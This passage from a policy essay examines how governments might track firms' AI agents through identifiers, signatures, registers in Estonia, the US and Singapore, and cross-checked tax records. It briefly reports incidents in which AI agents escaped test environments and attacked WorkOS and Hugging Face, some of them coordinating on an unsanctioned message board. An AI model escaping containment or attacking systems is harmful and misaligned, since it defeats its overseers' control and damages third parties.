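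A levy on the peak would be $30,000, and the firm could reduce it by leaving some of the day's claims until night. The law would also have to specify whether an agent counts as running while it waits for a customer to send a receipt. If every claim stayed open for three days, about 16,400 agents would be waiting at any moment. A provider could confirm how many requests arrived at the same time, but not how many agents were waiting. If the firm ran the model on its own servers, no provider could confirm either number.

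Permissions are a poor measure of how much work the software does, because it can use the same login for one claim or a million. They are better evidence of what the software can do. Each of the 21 permissions was granted by an insurer or a bank, which has its own record of granting it and would want to know if someone else was using it. The count stays the same however the firm divides its software, unless the firm asks for separate logins. Its main weakness is that software can use an employee's login, and the bank would then record a person's approval for a payment that no person had looked at.

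Counting agents still makes sense inside a firm. A manager who has to shut down faulty software needs a complete list of agents and has no reason to leave any out. An inspector could ask for that list after an accident, much as Norway's inspectors asked restaurants for the names of everyone at work. The trend in a single company's count is also informative if the company keeps the same definition of an agent and owes nothing on the total, as seems to be the case at BNY.

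For routine reports to the state, a count works best if someone other than the firm issues what officials count. The claims firm's bank, for example, could report that it lets three managers and one piece of software order payments from the firm's account. The total would still be four if the firm decided to describe the software as 10,000 agents.

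## How an AI agent is given a lasting identity

To report that one piece of software orders payments for the claims firm, a bank must be able to recognise that software and tell who is responsible for it. Companies often can't do that yet. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes an intrusion at WorkOS, which sells login software. On 30 October 2026, an intruder extracted a large number of records from one of the company's internal sales tools. A week later, WorkOS announced that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS hadn't traced the agent to its owner; the researcher had come forward after reading the company's first notice.

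An agent identifier is a code or cryptographic credential that singles out an agent and links it to its principal. If the intruder had carried one, WorkOS might have found the researcher on the first day.

### How a signature works

Most designs rely on public-key signatures. The claims firm generates two very large, mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. To sign a payment order for $2,300, the agent computes a signature from the text of the order and the private key. The bank checks the order and the signature against the public key. The check succeeds only if someone used the private key on exactly that text, so the check would fail if a fraudster changed $2,300 to $23,000 on the way.

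The bank still has to know whose public key it is using. For that it needs a certificate, signed by an organisation it trusts, which states that the key belongs to a certain name until a certain date.

### From application to revocation

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that describes an identifier's full life cycle. It builds on the domain name system, which translates names like example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use.

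Suppose the claims firm owns claims.example.com. It sends a registration authority the domain, the agent's version number, an address where others can reach the agent, and the public key, but not the private key. The authority asks the firm to put a particular value in its domain records or on its web server, which only someone who controls the domain can do. The authority then issues a certificate for the agent's full name, ans://v1.0.0.claims.example.com, and enters the registration in a log from which nothing can be deleted.

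When the agent contacts the bank, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. For a large payment, the bank could also consult the domain records and the log. The certificate check protects only the connection, so if the bank wants evidence that an official could verify a year later, the agent also has to sign the payment order.

The certificate eventually expires, and the authority checks who controls the domain before renewing it. If the firm retires the agent, it asks the authority to revoke the certificate. The draft sets a target of five minutes for the revocation to appear in the usual lists. The authority must also revoke a registration if it detects that someone else has taken over the domain.

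The first step is the weak one because the firm proves only that it controls a domain, not who it is. In the draft's example, a fraudster registers a domain that resembles a supplier's, gets a valid website certificate for it and asks for $50,000. A company can add its legal entity identifier, an international code for organisations, but the draft makes this optional. A tax office would need that field to be compulsory to trace an agent's name to a taxpayer.

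### What each design ties together

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, a much smaller unit than a registered program. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. The paper proposes IDs at this level because an attacker may hijack one session while the others work normally. Part of the ID is the same for every instance of the system and part is unique. The ID can also link to information such as safety certificates and past incidents. If each claim took one conversation, the claims firm would use about 5,500 IDs a day.

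*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link a person, an agent and a permission using three signed credentials. These are called tokens in the paper, but they are unrelated to the tokens that providers bill for. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and sets limits and usually an expiry date. A manager at the claims firm could sign one that lets the agent order payments of up to $5,000 until Friday.

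*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) gives a similar sample credential for an email assistant. It lists the model, the company behind the model and the user who delegated the work, and it is valid for one day. An agent can therefore keep a lasting identity with short-lived credentials, as long as each new one refers to the same agent and user.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want to link agents to their principals without making the link public. Their proposal came from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and regulators. The principal registers the agent with a third-party registry and gets a pseudonymous identifier, like a licence plate. A bank, for example, could confirm that the identifier exists and, if the agent caused harm, ask the registry to trace the agent. The registry could leave sensitive details with a neutral third party that would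 disclose them only through due legal process.

These identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that each counterparty sees a different one. The firm's 20 insurers and its bank would then hold 21 codes for one agent and couldn't tell that they were dealing with the same software. That protects the firm's privacy but gives the state very little administrative visibility, because without regular reports from the registry, officials would learn who the principal was only after something had gone wrong.

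A legal entity identifier is a code that identifies a company, whatever domain it uses, but not its individual agents. A verifiable version adds a digital signature, so that a company can prove the code is its own and not one it copied from a public list. If the claims firm registered agents under five domains, the code would connect all five to the firm, which makes it the most useful link for a tax office.

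### The demonstration in Singapore

In October 2026, GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google presented Chain of Trust, a system they had developed with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. According to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*, it verified agents' identities during transactions across independent platforms. Infoblox and GoDaddy had already backed two complementary standards, one for finding agents through the domain name system and another, ANS, for checking who they are (Infoblox and GoDaddy, 2026).

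Singapore hasn't adopted any of this as policy. The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament on 4 November that the work would help the government decide whether it needed a national registry. Lau said that agents acting for people cannot answer for them. She was replying to Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament who wants a registry modelled on Singpass, the country's digital identity system for people.

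The companies also have a commercial interest. GoDaddy sells domain names, and it would gain if every agent needed one. A rival design, DNSid, comes from another domain company, Identity Digital. ANS is no longer GoDaddy's project alone. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to take on the project, and did so on 10 November. ANS is still immature. CircleID cites a June security review that found the sample software used mock cryptography for demonstration.

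### When the agent changes

It is less clear what makes an AI agent the same agent over time than what makes a person the same person. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the question of which of two copies is the original, and points out that the answer affects who is accountable. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) requires an agent's identity, memory and code to continue, so the agent can switch models and remain the same agent. Chan and colleagues would change part of an agent's ID if its model changed. Keeping the same identity across models suits someone who wants a personal assistant to carry on as before, while changing the ID suits a bank that wants to know if a different model is now ordering the payments.

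Suppose the claims firm registers a payment agent in March. In April it starts a second copy for busy hours, and in May it switches both to a cheaper model. In June it clears the agent's memory, and in July the agent starts a sub-agent to look up the price of a car door. The table shows what happens to the original identity under each design. Some designs lack a rule for some of these events, so some entries are inferences from what the design ties the identity to.

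| Design | Second copy | New model | Memory cleared | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Splits, with a link to the original | Changes in part | Lost, because a new session gets a new ID | Splits, with a link to the parent |
| South and colleagues | Kept if the copies share credentials, otherwise splits | User's identity kept, but a new agent credential needs a new permission | Kept | Splits if it gets its own permission |
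| Hadfield and colleagues | Splits, and the registry records the ancestry | Kept, with an updated profile | Kept | Splits, and the registry records the ancestry |
| Legal entity identifier | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| ANS | Kept if the copies share a certificate | Domain kept, version changes | Kept | Kept unless the firm registers it separately |

If two copies of a firm's AI agent use the same private key, nobody can tell their signatures apart. A bank could trace a fraudulent payment to the firm but not to a particular copy. That is enough for officials who only want to know who is responsible, but an engineer looking for the fault needs to know which copy made the payment.

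ANS requires a new registration every time the software or its capabilities change, even for a one-line fix, although a software kit reduces the work to a single command. The log records which version the firm declared and when, but not which version is running. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while its certificate stays valid. They leave technical proof of what is running to future work.

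Clearing the agent's memory matters least for most of these designs, because they don't depend on what it remembers. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) benchmarks whether agents stay true to a declared identity when the model changes, and distinguishes this from proof that two runs belong to the same principal. Signing requires the firm's key, so an agent that still has the key can sign after its memory is cleared, while copying its memory without the key isn't enough to sign.

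Sub-agents are the hardest case. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a common login standard assumes a person gives consent on the spot and the permission passes only one step. An agent may work hours later and call several services in a row. No widely used credential carries a chain of delegation that others can verify, so developers often let the agent reuse the person's login. At the claims firm, the insurer's records might then show that a manager had looked up the car door when an agent had done it.

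The links between parent and child that Chan and colleagues describe would help here. In one of their scenarios, an agent starts several sub-agents to make scam calls, and the police follow the links back to the user. But they accept that a user could avoid a link by manually copying the earlier inputs into a new session.

An agent can also change owners while its software and domain name stay the same. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026), GoDaddy's strategy and legal chief, imagines a supplier buying the purchasing agent its customers use this way and nudging it to recommend the supplier's products. ANS would check for changes in who controls the domain and who is registered as its owner. If the supplier bought the whole company that owned the domain, those records could stay the same and the checks would probably miss the sale.

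### Numbering robots in China

China's codes for humanoid robots avoid most of these problems because each code belongs to a physical machine. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* describes a 29-digit number that every humanoid is supposed to get before it leaves the factory. Two digits identify the country, four the manufacturer, six the product model and 17 the individual unit. More than 28,000 robots across 200 product models already have a number, and the authorities plan to track each machine until it is recycled.

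A robot keeps its number even when its owner installs a new AI model or wipes its memory, and nobody can quickly copy its body. A hotel with three cleaning robots would therefore have three numbers, however it described the robots. But each number identifies the manufacturer, not the hotel, so officials would need a separate record of who owned or operated the robot. The numbers also wouldn't show whether one AI system on a distant server controlled all three.

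### What governments can check now

Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, assessed existing identity systems in a webinar on 11 November 2026. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports her ratings:

| What a government service needs to establish | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who approved the action, using a national ID | Strong |
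| On whose behalf the agent is acting | Partial |
| Whether a person may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this action is within the agent's authority | To be built |

The ratings are lower for the checks officials would need to track firms through their agents' records. A national ID system can confirm that a particular manager approved the claims firm's agent. But proof that she had the authority to approve it for the company often rests on administrative records alone, and no system yet confirms that her approval covered a $2,300 payment.

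Eichholtzer wants every grant of authority to record who gave it, who may act and for whom, what they may do, whether it is still valid, and whether they can pass it on. Finland already does part of this for people through Suomi.fi, which lets other online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or an organisation. Eichholtzer also advises giving agents their own time-limited credentials, never a citizen's login, so that the records would keep agents' actions separate from people's.

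Even a perfect identity check wouldn't make an agent safe. William Zhang compared such a check to taking teenagers' names at the door of a party, which doesn't stop them from wrecking the house.

### What a signature proves

If the claims firm's agent signs an order and the payment turns out fraudulent, the signature is strong evidence that someone with the firm's private key approved that exact text. If the certificate also contains a verified company code, the bank knows which legal entity has to answer for the payment. That remains true after the firm copies the agent, changes its model and clears its memory. The firm could still argue that someone stole the key. Chan and colleagues warn that owners can lend IDs to others, and that investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

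A signature can't prove that the agent signed everything it did. If it settled 2 million claims but signed the paperwork for only 1.9 million, every signature would pass the bank's check, and none would reveal the other 100,000. The ANS log has the same limit. Anyone can detect that an entry has disappeared, but not that the firm runs a second agent it never registered, whereas a clerk left off the firm's wage reports could complain.

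Someone outside the firm therefore has to insist on signatures. Chan and colleagues suggest that payment services could slow down agents without an ID but should still let them in, so the firm could still operate unsigned. A bank that refused unsigned orders from software would get a much fuller record, although an agent with an employee's login could still pass as a person. The record would also cover only payments, so if the agent wrongly rejected a claim, the bank would have no order to check.

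## Registers of AI agents and who complies with them

A register of AI agents is meant to let officials find agents that haven't contacted them, and the people or firms responsible, whereas an identifier lets a bank recognise an agent that has contacted it. How well a register works depends on who has to file, what they record, who can check the entries, and what they lose by not registering. Estonia has taken the idea as far as a government bill, but the bill is much narrower than the plan its prime minister announced.

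### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed his AI advisory board's proposal to create "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the codes would let agents act for people, companies or organisations within set limits. For example, an owner could let an agent view data but not change it, or act only up to a certain sum of money. The plan would have covered a business like the claims firm.

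Some people already give agents much wider access. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* mentions an e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, who has Anthropic's Claude deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts. The e-resident only occasionally has to enter a code in Smart-ID, an app for logging in and signing. The tax authority presumably can't tell when Claude is using its services rather than the e-resident.

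The government soon dropped the idea of ID codes. In September Anni Lehari, who leads a state project on AI agents, said agents wouldn't get personal identification codes and the announcement had been a communications tactic, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*. Estonians trust their personal codes, and Lehari didn't want to risk that trust on a technology that might look very different in two years. Lawyers had also objected. One, Peeter P. Mõtsküla, wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". Meelis Kull, an AI professor at the University of Tartu, thought codes were a sensible way to establish whom an agent acts for, as long as people could withdraw its authority.

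By October, Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, had a bill that would let a person register an extra code, the agent code, for software to use when acting for them in public or private information systems. The codes would go into a central database where others could look up whom an agent represents. The initial plan had also let companies register and let one person register several agents, but the bill allowed only private individuals to register, with one agent each. The government would decide later whether to loosen these limits.

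The ministry allowed 12 days for comments on the bill. Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) reported criticism from practitioners, state agencies and lawyers. The Government Office was the only institution that had approved the bill by the deadline.

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent in an 11-page response that called the text deficient and contradictory and said adopting it as it stood would be dangerous. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argued that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also has a strong way to prove its identity and sign. Estonians do this with an ID card and PIN codes, or an equivalent on their phones. If they gave all their powers to an agent with weaker protection, the whole system would become less secure. Ansper also objected that the ministry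 had written the law before anyone had designed the technology.

Vahtras replied that legal and technical groups were working in parallel, and that the law had to come first because outdated laws often hold up innovation. She also stressed that the code was voluntary and imposed no duty on any person or service provider. If secure signing for agents proved too difficult or expensive, the state would lose little by abandoning the plan.

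That is a fair answer to the charge of danger, at least until the codes go live, because a code that nobody can use yet can't expose anyone's account. But it also means the register would be of limited use, since people who don't want an entry can leave themselves out, and a bank that never asks for the code won't notice that they have.

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications was worried about who would be responsible for mistakes. Its president, Ats Albre, gave the example of an entrepreneur who asks an agent to send business data to Statistics Estonia. He said the bill didn't make responsibilities clear enough, and wanted the person to remain responsible. States learn about firms partly through such reports, and if an agent makes up a turnover figure, the statistics office needs a person to question about it.

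The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a unique agent code. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), in the business paper Деловые ведомости, the main purpose is to distinguish what people do themselves from what agents do for them. The article adds that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. Parliament has to pass the bill before anyone can register, and Vahtras wanted the law changed by the end of the year.

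### What the code would show about a firm

Estonia's register would leave out companies, so the claims firm would have no entry if it moved to Tallinn, whether it ran one agent or 10,000.

If a firm automated and went from 200 employees to 12, and each employee registered one agent for personal use, such as finding a cheaper phone plan, the employees' entries would fall from 200 to 12. An official who judged the firm by these entries would wrongly conclude that it had cut its use of AI by 94%.

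A manager might be able to file the firm's tax return using her own agent code. The tax authority would then learn that software had submitted the return. But the code would identify the manager rather than the firm, and she might also file for three other companies. The agents that settle claims wouldn't appear at all, because they deal with insurers and a bank and might never log in to a government service.

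Estonia may still bring companies in by another route. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes the project Lehari leads, which has a budget of €1 million and runs until April 2028. The project is developing a way for public services to check what an agent is allowed to do for a person or a business. Permission to read information wouldn't include permission to act, and neither permission would determine when a person has to sign. For instance, an agent might be able to look up the claims firm's tax balance but not file its return.

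The project can build on Pääsuke, an existing system for checking who may represent whom. Much work remains, because Estonia has about 800 direct public services and, according to Lehari, neither an overview of AI in them nor a secure way to give AI access to them. If those services eventually recorded the company behind each agent, officials would learn which firms dealt with the state through software, but not how much of a firm's other work the software did.

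### Registering the provider

The main American proposal, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, would require companies that supply AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In return, people could appoint an agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them on large online platforms, and the platforms would have to admit it on the same terms as a human user. Warner published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July.

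Outside bodies could certify a provider, and the FTC would presume that a certified provider followed the rules unless someone showed otherwise. A platform that refused an agent access would have to report the refusal to the FTC. If a provider broke the rules, the FTC could remove it from the register and seek penalties, which could be calculated per user.

Providers would also have a commercial reason to register. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's summary of the June draft, *AI AGENT Act*, presents the bill largely as a way for start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies. A small company whose shopping agent can't access a large store would probably be glad to register.

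The claims firm would have no reason to register. It uses agents for its own work and doesn't supply them to consumers, and an insurer's claims system is unlikely to count as a large online platform. Its provider might be on the register, but officials could learn no more about the claims firm from that than they could learn about who employs clerks from a list of payroll software companies. The bill would make agents keep auditable records of what they do, but that duty doesn't extend to filing them.

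Warner cited a recent attack in support of the bill. On 16 July Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. METR, a research organisation that investigated, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. A register of providers would have had a single entry for all of them, under OpenAI's name. Hugging Face might have found a contact there, but only once it suspected OpenAI.

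The bill is with the Senate commerce committee and, like the bills on layoffs, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose is closer to what a tax office would want because it requires the principal to register. The table compares it with the Estonian and American designs.

| | Estonia's agent code | AI AGENT Act | Hadfield and colleagues' registry |
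|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | A private individual | The agent's provider | The principal |
| What the entry identifies | One person's agent | A company that supplies consumer agents | An agent and, in confidence, its principal |
| Who could check it | Services that look up the code | Certifiers, platforms and the FTC | The registry, and anyone who looks up the identifier |
| What staying off it costs | Nothing | Guaranteed access to large platforms | Whatever others refuse to unidentified agents |

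If Singapore sets up a national register of AI agents, officials would learn more about firms by building it on Corppass, which companies use to deal with the government, than on Singpass, which identifies people. Singapore's register for public officers' AI agents and the United Arab Emirates' control system for federal AI agents cover the state's own software, so a private firm wouldn't appear in either. A government can check such a list fairly easily because it owns many of the systems the agents log in to.

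### How a register fails

If a country requires every business to register its agents and the claims firm never does, nothing happens, because the agents had no earlier entries for the state to notice missing. The IRS, by contrast, can see when an employer stops filing payroll returns.

A fine helps only if the firm thinks it is likely enough to get caught. If registering costs *c*, the fine is *F* and the chance of detection is *q*, a firm that cares only about money registers when *qF* is greater than *c*. With a cost of $2,000 and a fine of $10,000, the chance of detection has to be above 20%. The cost also includes whatever the firm thinks registering might lead to, such as inspections, bad publicity or a future tax on everything in the register.

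A firm that does register can list any number of agents as one entry, since it decides how to divide its software. The claims firm could truthfully list a single "claims service", and the entry would be the same whether the firm settled 2,000 claims a year or 20 million.

The principal named in an entry may also have little to do with the agent. A limit of one agent per person, like Estonia's, gives anyone who wants three a reason to register two under relatives' names. A company can also set up a subsidiary with $100 in the bank and register it as the principal. The insurer that looks up the agent after a fraud will find a real company that can't pay. Requiring the principal to carry insurance could guard against this, since the principal's insurer would want to know who controlled the agent and what it did.

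Entries that were accurate at first go out of date. If a fifth of the accurate entries become wrong each year and nobody corrects them, about half (0.8³ = 51%) are still right after three years. A firm that has retired an agent gains nothing by deleting its entry, and a thief with the agent's old credentials benefits if the entry stays. If entries expired unless firms renewed them, the abandoned ones would be removed. But a busy manager can renew an entry without reading it, so a renewal mostly shows that someone at the firm still responds to renewal notices.

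### What happened to earlier registers

Britain's register of company owners has had most of these problems. Since 2016, companies have had to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, or controls them in some other way. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness found about 335,000 companies on the register that declared no such person and more than 10,000 that named a foreign company, which the rules allow only in limited circumstances. Five people were listed as the owners of over 6,000 companies between them.

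Many of the 335,000 companies may have been telling the truth. If four partners each own a quarter of a company, none of them owns more than 25%. An official looking at the entry can't tell such a company from one hiding its owner, and in 2018 Companies House, the registrar, had little power to check.

Companies House, the UK's company registrar, now has more power. Identity checks became compulsory for new directors and owners in November 2025, and the government gave existing ones about a year to comply in stages. The checks should remove invented people from the register. They are less useful against nominal owners, because a passport doesn't show whether its holder controls the company.

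The United States tried something similar with the Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2024. The Treasury expected it to cover about 32 million existing companies. The law exempted firms with more than 20 full-time American employees, more than $5 million in annual receipts and an office in the country, presumably because the government already had enough information about them.

This is a rare case of a reporting duty that can start to apply when a firm cuts staff. If the claims firm charged $9 a claim, it would have receipts of $18 million. With those receipts, an office and 200 employees, it would have been exempt, but with only 12 employees it would have had to report its owners. An agent register could copy that rule and apply to firms with high revenue and few staff.

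The American register lost nearly all of its companies before it was much use. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. A government that stopped relying on payroll records because it had an agent register could lose its information about firms through a similar exemption.

New York City's law on hiring algorithms leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it covers them. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a requirement that employers who use certain automated hiring tools get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

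The audit rate was below 5%, but the researchers couldn't say how many employers had broken the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. An employer with no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance". An agent register would have the same problem if it covered only agents that work with "limited human direction", since the claims firm would judge how much direction its 12 employees gave.

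The city did little to find out. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the responsible department received two complaints about these tools in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one that seemed not to comply, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32. Rejected applicants rarely know that software assessed them, so they were unlikely to complain. The insurers' customers would be in much the same position with the claims firm.

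US federal agencies have had to list their own uses of AI since a presidential order in December 2020. They have less reason than firms to leave uses off the list, since they owe no tax on the entries and have no competitors to hide them from. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed for *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). But only five of the 20 had given complete information on every use.

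The published lists then grew from about 710 uses in 2023 to more than 1,700 in 2024. Some of that growth came from new uses of AI and some from better reporting, but the totals alone don't show how much came from each. The Trump administration kept the annual inventory when it rewrote the rules on federal AI in April 2025. The lists are still useful for finding out what a particular agency does with AI, but they are a poor measure of how fast the government is automating. A new register of firms' agents would probably be just as misleading in its first few years.

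### Making access depend on registration

Supporters of a register can reply that these schemes offered little in return for information. If unregistered agents couldn't use a bank, a platform or a court, firms would register without waiting for an inspector.

Since 2022, Britain has required foreign companies that own property there to register their owners. Companies that fail to register normally can't sell or mortgage the property, which is a much bigger threat than a small fine. Yet Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) found in *Catch Me If You Can* that for 71% of the properties held through foreign companies, information about the owner was missing or closed to the public. The law allowed most of these gaps, especially where a trust was involved. Blocking sales gives companies a strong reason to register, but the entry can still be of little use if the law requires the wrong information.

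Banks would probably be the best place to require registration for the claims firm, because its agents have to pay people. The rule would need to cover every bank, or the firm could move its account to one that didn't require registration. It would also have to deal with agents that use a person's login. To avoid registering, the firm could have an employee approve each payment. At ten seconds each, approving 2 million payments would take about 5,600 hours a year, or nearly three full-time jobs, so registering the agent would be cheaper. But if the bank accepts a single approval for the day's 5,500 payments, approving them would take the employee only ten seconds a day.

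Ansper's objection in Estonia also applies here. A bank can insist on a registered agent only if it can tell an agent from a person, and it can't do that if the person has given the agent the means to log in. The e-resident's Smart-ID codes offer some protection because a person has to be there to enter them, but they don't prove that the person read what Claude had prepared.

Platforms have the same difficulty. The AI AGENT Act would give registered agents a separate way to access platforms, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's own browser and accesses the platform as the user. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, alleging that its shopping agent was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's rights. As long as agents can access platforms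 as the user, a provider that doesn't register loses only the guarantee that platforms won't block its agents.

Barring unregistered firms from suing is a weaker way to enforce registration. American states already do this to companies from other states. A company that does business in a state without registering usually can't bring a lawsuit there until it registers, but its contracts remain valid and it can still defend itself if sued. It can therefore put off registering until it has a reason to go to court. If the same rule applied to agents, the claims firm could run one for five years and register it the week before suing an insurer over an unpaid bill. The register would then be a better record of which firms had disputes than of which had automated.

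A tougher rule would make contracts unenforceable if an unregistered agent had agreed to them. That would give firms a reason to register their agents, but it would also hurt the other party to the contract. A customer who had accepted a $2,300 settlement from the claims firm's agent might be unable to collect it because the firm hadn't registered the agent. Lawmakers could penalize only the firm by letting the customer, but not the firm, enforce such a contract.

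Whoever controls access also needs an incentive to check for unregistered agents. British banks have had to refund many victims of payment scams since October 2024, which gives them a financial interest in spotting suspicious transfers. If a bank had to cover losses from payments ordered by unregistered software, it would have a similar interest in spotting signs of that software, such as one employee at the claims firm appearing to approve payments at four in the morning every day of the year.

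## Matching the records of buyers, sellers and banks

Besides odd payment times, the claims firm's bank can see how much the firm pays its AI provider each month. The provider knows what it billed, and the 20 insurers know how many settled claims they got back. None of them works for the firm, so it can't easily tell them what to write down. According to VoxDev's summary of Kleven and colleagues' model, trading partners are witnesses much as employees are. Automation removed 188 witnesses from the claims firm, but these 22 companies remain.

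### What outsiders already report

American businesses file some returns about one another. A firm that pays a freelancer for personal services reports the payment on Form 1099-NEC. The reporting threshold rose from $600 a year to $2,000 in 2026 (Weissman, *Tax Bill Changes 1099 Reporting Thresholds*). If the claims firm had replaced its clerks with 188 American freelancers at similar pay, it would have had to file 188 forms. It files none for its AI agents, because renting a model isn't a personal service.

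Card companies and payment apps file Form 1099-K, which gives a seller's total receipts. According to the IRS (2025), payment apps have to file only if the seller receives more than $20,000 from more than 200 transactions. Card payments have no minimum. The form doesn't list customers, so if the claims firm paid by card, its $600,000 would appear only as part of the provider's total.

Congress has already backed away from wider reporting of this kind. In 2021 it cut the reporting threshold for payment apps to $600 and dropped the 200-transaction test. The IRS delayed the change and then planned to phase it in, but in 2025 Congress restored the old limits retroactively, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Changes 1099 Thresholds* (2025).

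Countries with a value-added tax often collect more records of transactions. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) describes Ecuador's system, where a firm that wants to deduct its purchases must list how much it bought from each supplier, with the supplier's tax number. Firms with annual sales above $200,000, and some others, must also list their sales to each business customer. The tax authority has collected these lists digitally since 2007 and can compare them with card sales, customs data and records from financial institutions. An AI provider in Ecuador that met the sales threshold would already have to name the claims firm as a customer.

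### A return from the provider

The United States could ask only AI companies for something similar. This illustrative design would go further than Irwin and colleagues' plan, in which cloud companies check a provider's token count, by also checking the customer.

1. Each January, providers send the tax office one line per business customer, with the customer's tax number, the amount billed and the number of tokens. Cloud companies do the same for rented chips. The customer gets a copy, as an employee gets a copy of a W-2.
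2. The customer enters its AI spending on a separate line of its tax return, with each supplier's tax number.
3. Banks report how much each business paid during the year to companies on a list of providers.
4. The tax office compares the three totals and checks whether the customer has an entry in the agent register.

Little of this exists in the United States. The claims firm's tax return has no separate line for AI, providers and banks don't routinely send in their figures, and Congress would have to create the register.

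The provider and its customer would have partly opposed interests even without a tax on AI. Suppose both pay 21% tax on their profits. If the provider doesn't report $100,000 that the claims firm paid it, the provider saves $21,000. For their records to match, the claims firm would have to give up a deduction worth $21,000, so together they would gain nothing. By contrast, a Norwegian employer and worker who hid 100 kroner of wages were about 20 kroner better off. The House bill's 3% tax would make the record slightly less trustworthy, because the two companies could then save up to $3,000 by hiding the same payment.

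These interests conflict less if one side makes a loss and so owes no income tax. A bigger weakness is that the firm can mislabel the expense and still deduct it. If it entered the $600,000 as consulting fees, its tax bill would stay the same, and only the provider's return would reveal the false label.

### Receipts in Chile

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested in Chile whether sellers report their sales more honestly when buyers hold records of them. Under Chile's 19% value-added tax, a business customer wants a receipt so that it can claim a credit for the tax it paid, but a household can't claim the credit and so has no tax reason to ask for a receipt.

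Starting in December 2008, the tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms. The letter said they had been selected for analysis and could be audited if officials found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms got no letter. After the first mailing, the median firm's declared tax rose by about 12% compared with the firms that got no letter, and the effect took about 15 months to fade. A dummy letter about the authority's website had no such effect, so firms were reacting to the threat of an audit and not just to official mail.

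Firms responded to the letter mainly by declaring more sales to households. Among 133,156 firms that sold to both households and businesses, the letter raised the share declaring more household sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to businesses, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pomeranz attributes the difference to firms having less to correct where the buyer kept a receipt.

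Household and business sales differ in other ways, so a second experiment tested the effect of receipts more directly. The authority picked 5,600 very small firms it suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them that an audit was coming. After administrative delays and a large earthquake, auditors reached 1,527 of the firms and copied the names of suppliers and clients from their books. Suppliers of the warned firms became about four percentage points more likely to declare more tax than a year earlier, while clients showed no significant change. This fits the idea that warned firms began to insist on receipts for their purchases, which exposed their suppliers' sales.

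At the time, most Chilean firms kept their purchase records in handwritten books and didn't send them to the tax authority. The receipts apparently deterred evasion anyway, because an auditor might come and read them. But the suspected firms had been able to ignore receipts until they were warned, so a second record does little to deter evasion if nobody expects officials to look at it.

Pomeranz also found that small firms reacted to the letters more strongly than large ones, as the whistle-blower model predicts. On one measure, almost two thirds of that difference disappeared when she controlled for small firms' larger share of sales to households, though she warns against reading too much into the exact fraction. A 12-person firm that sells only to insurers may therefore have fewer chances to cheat than a typical firm of its size.

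### Paying customers to check

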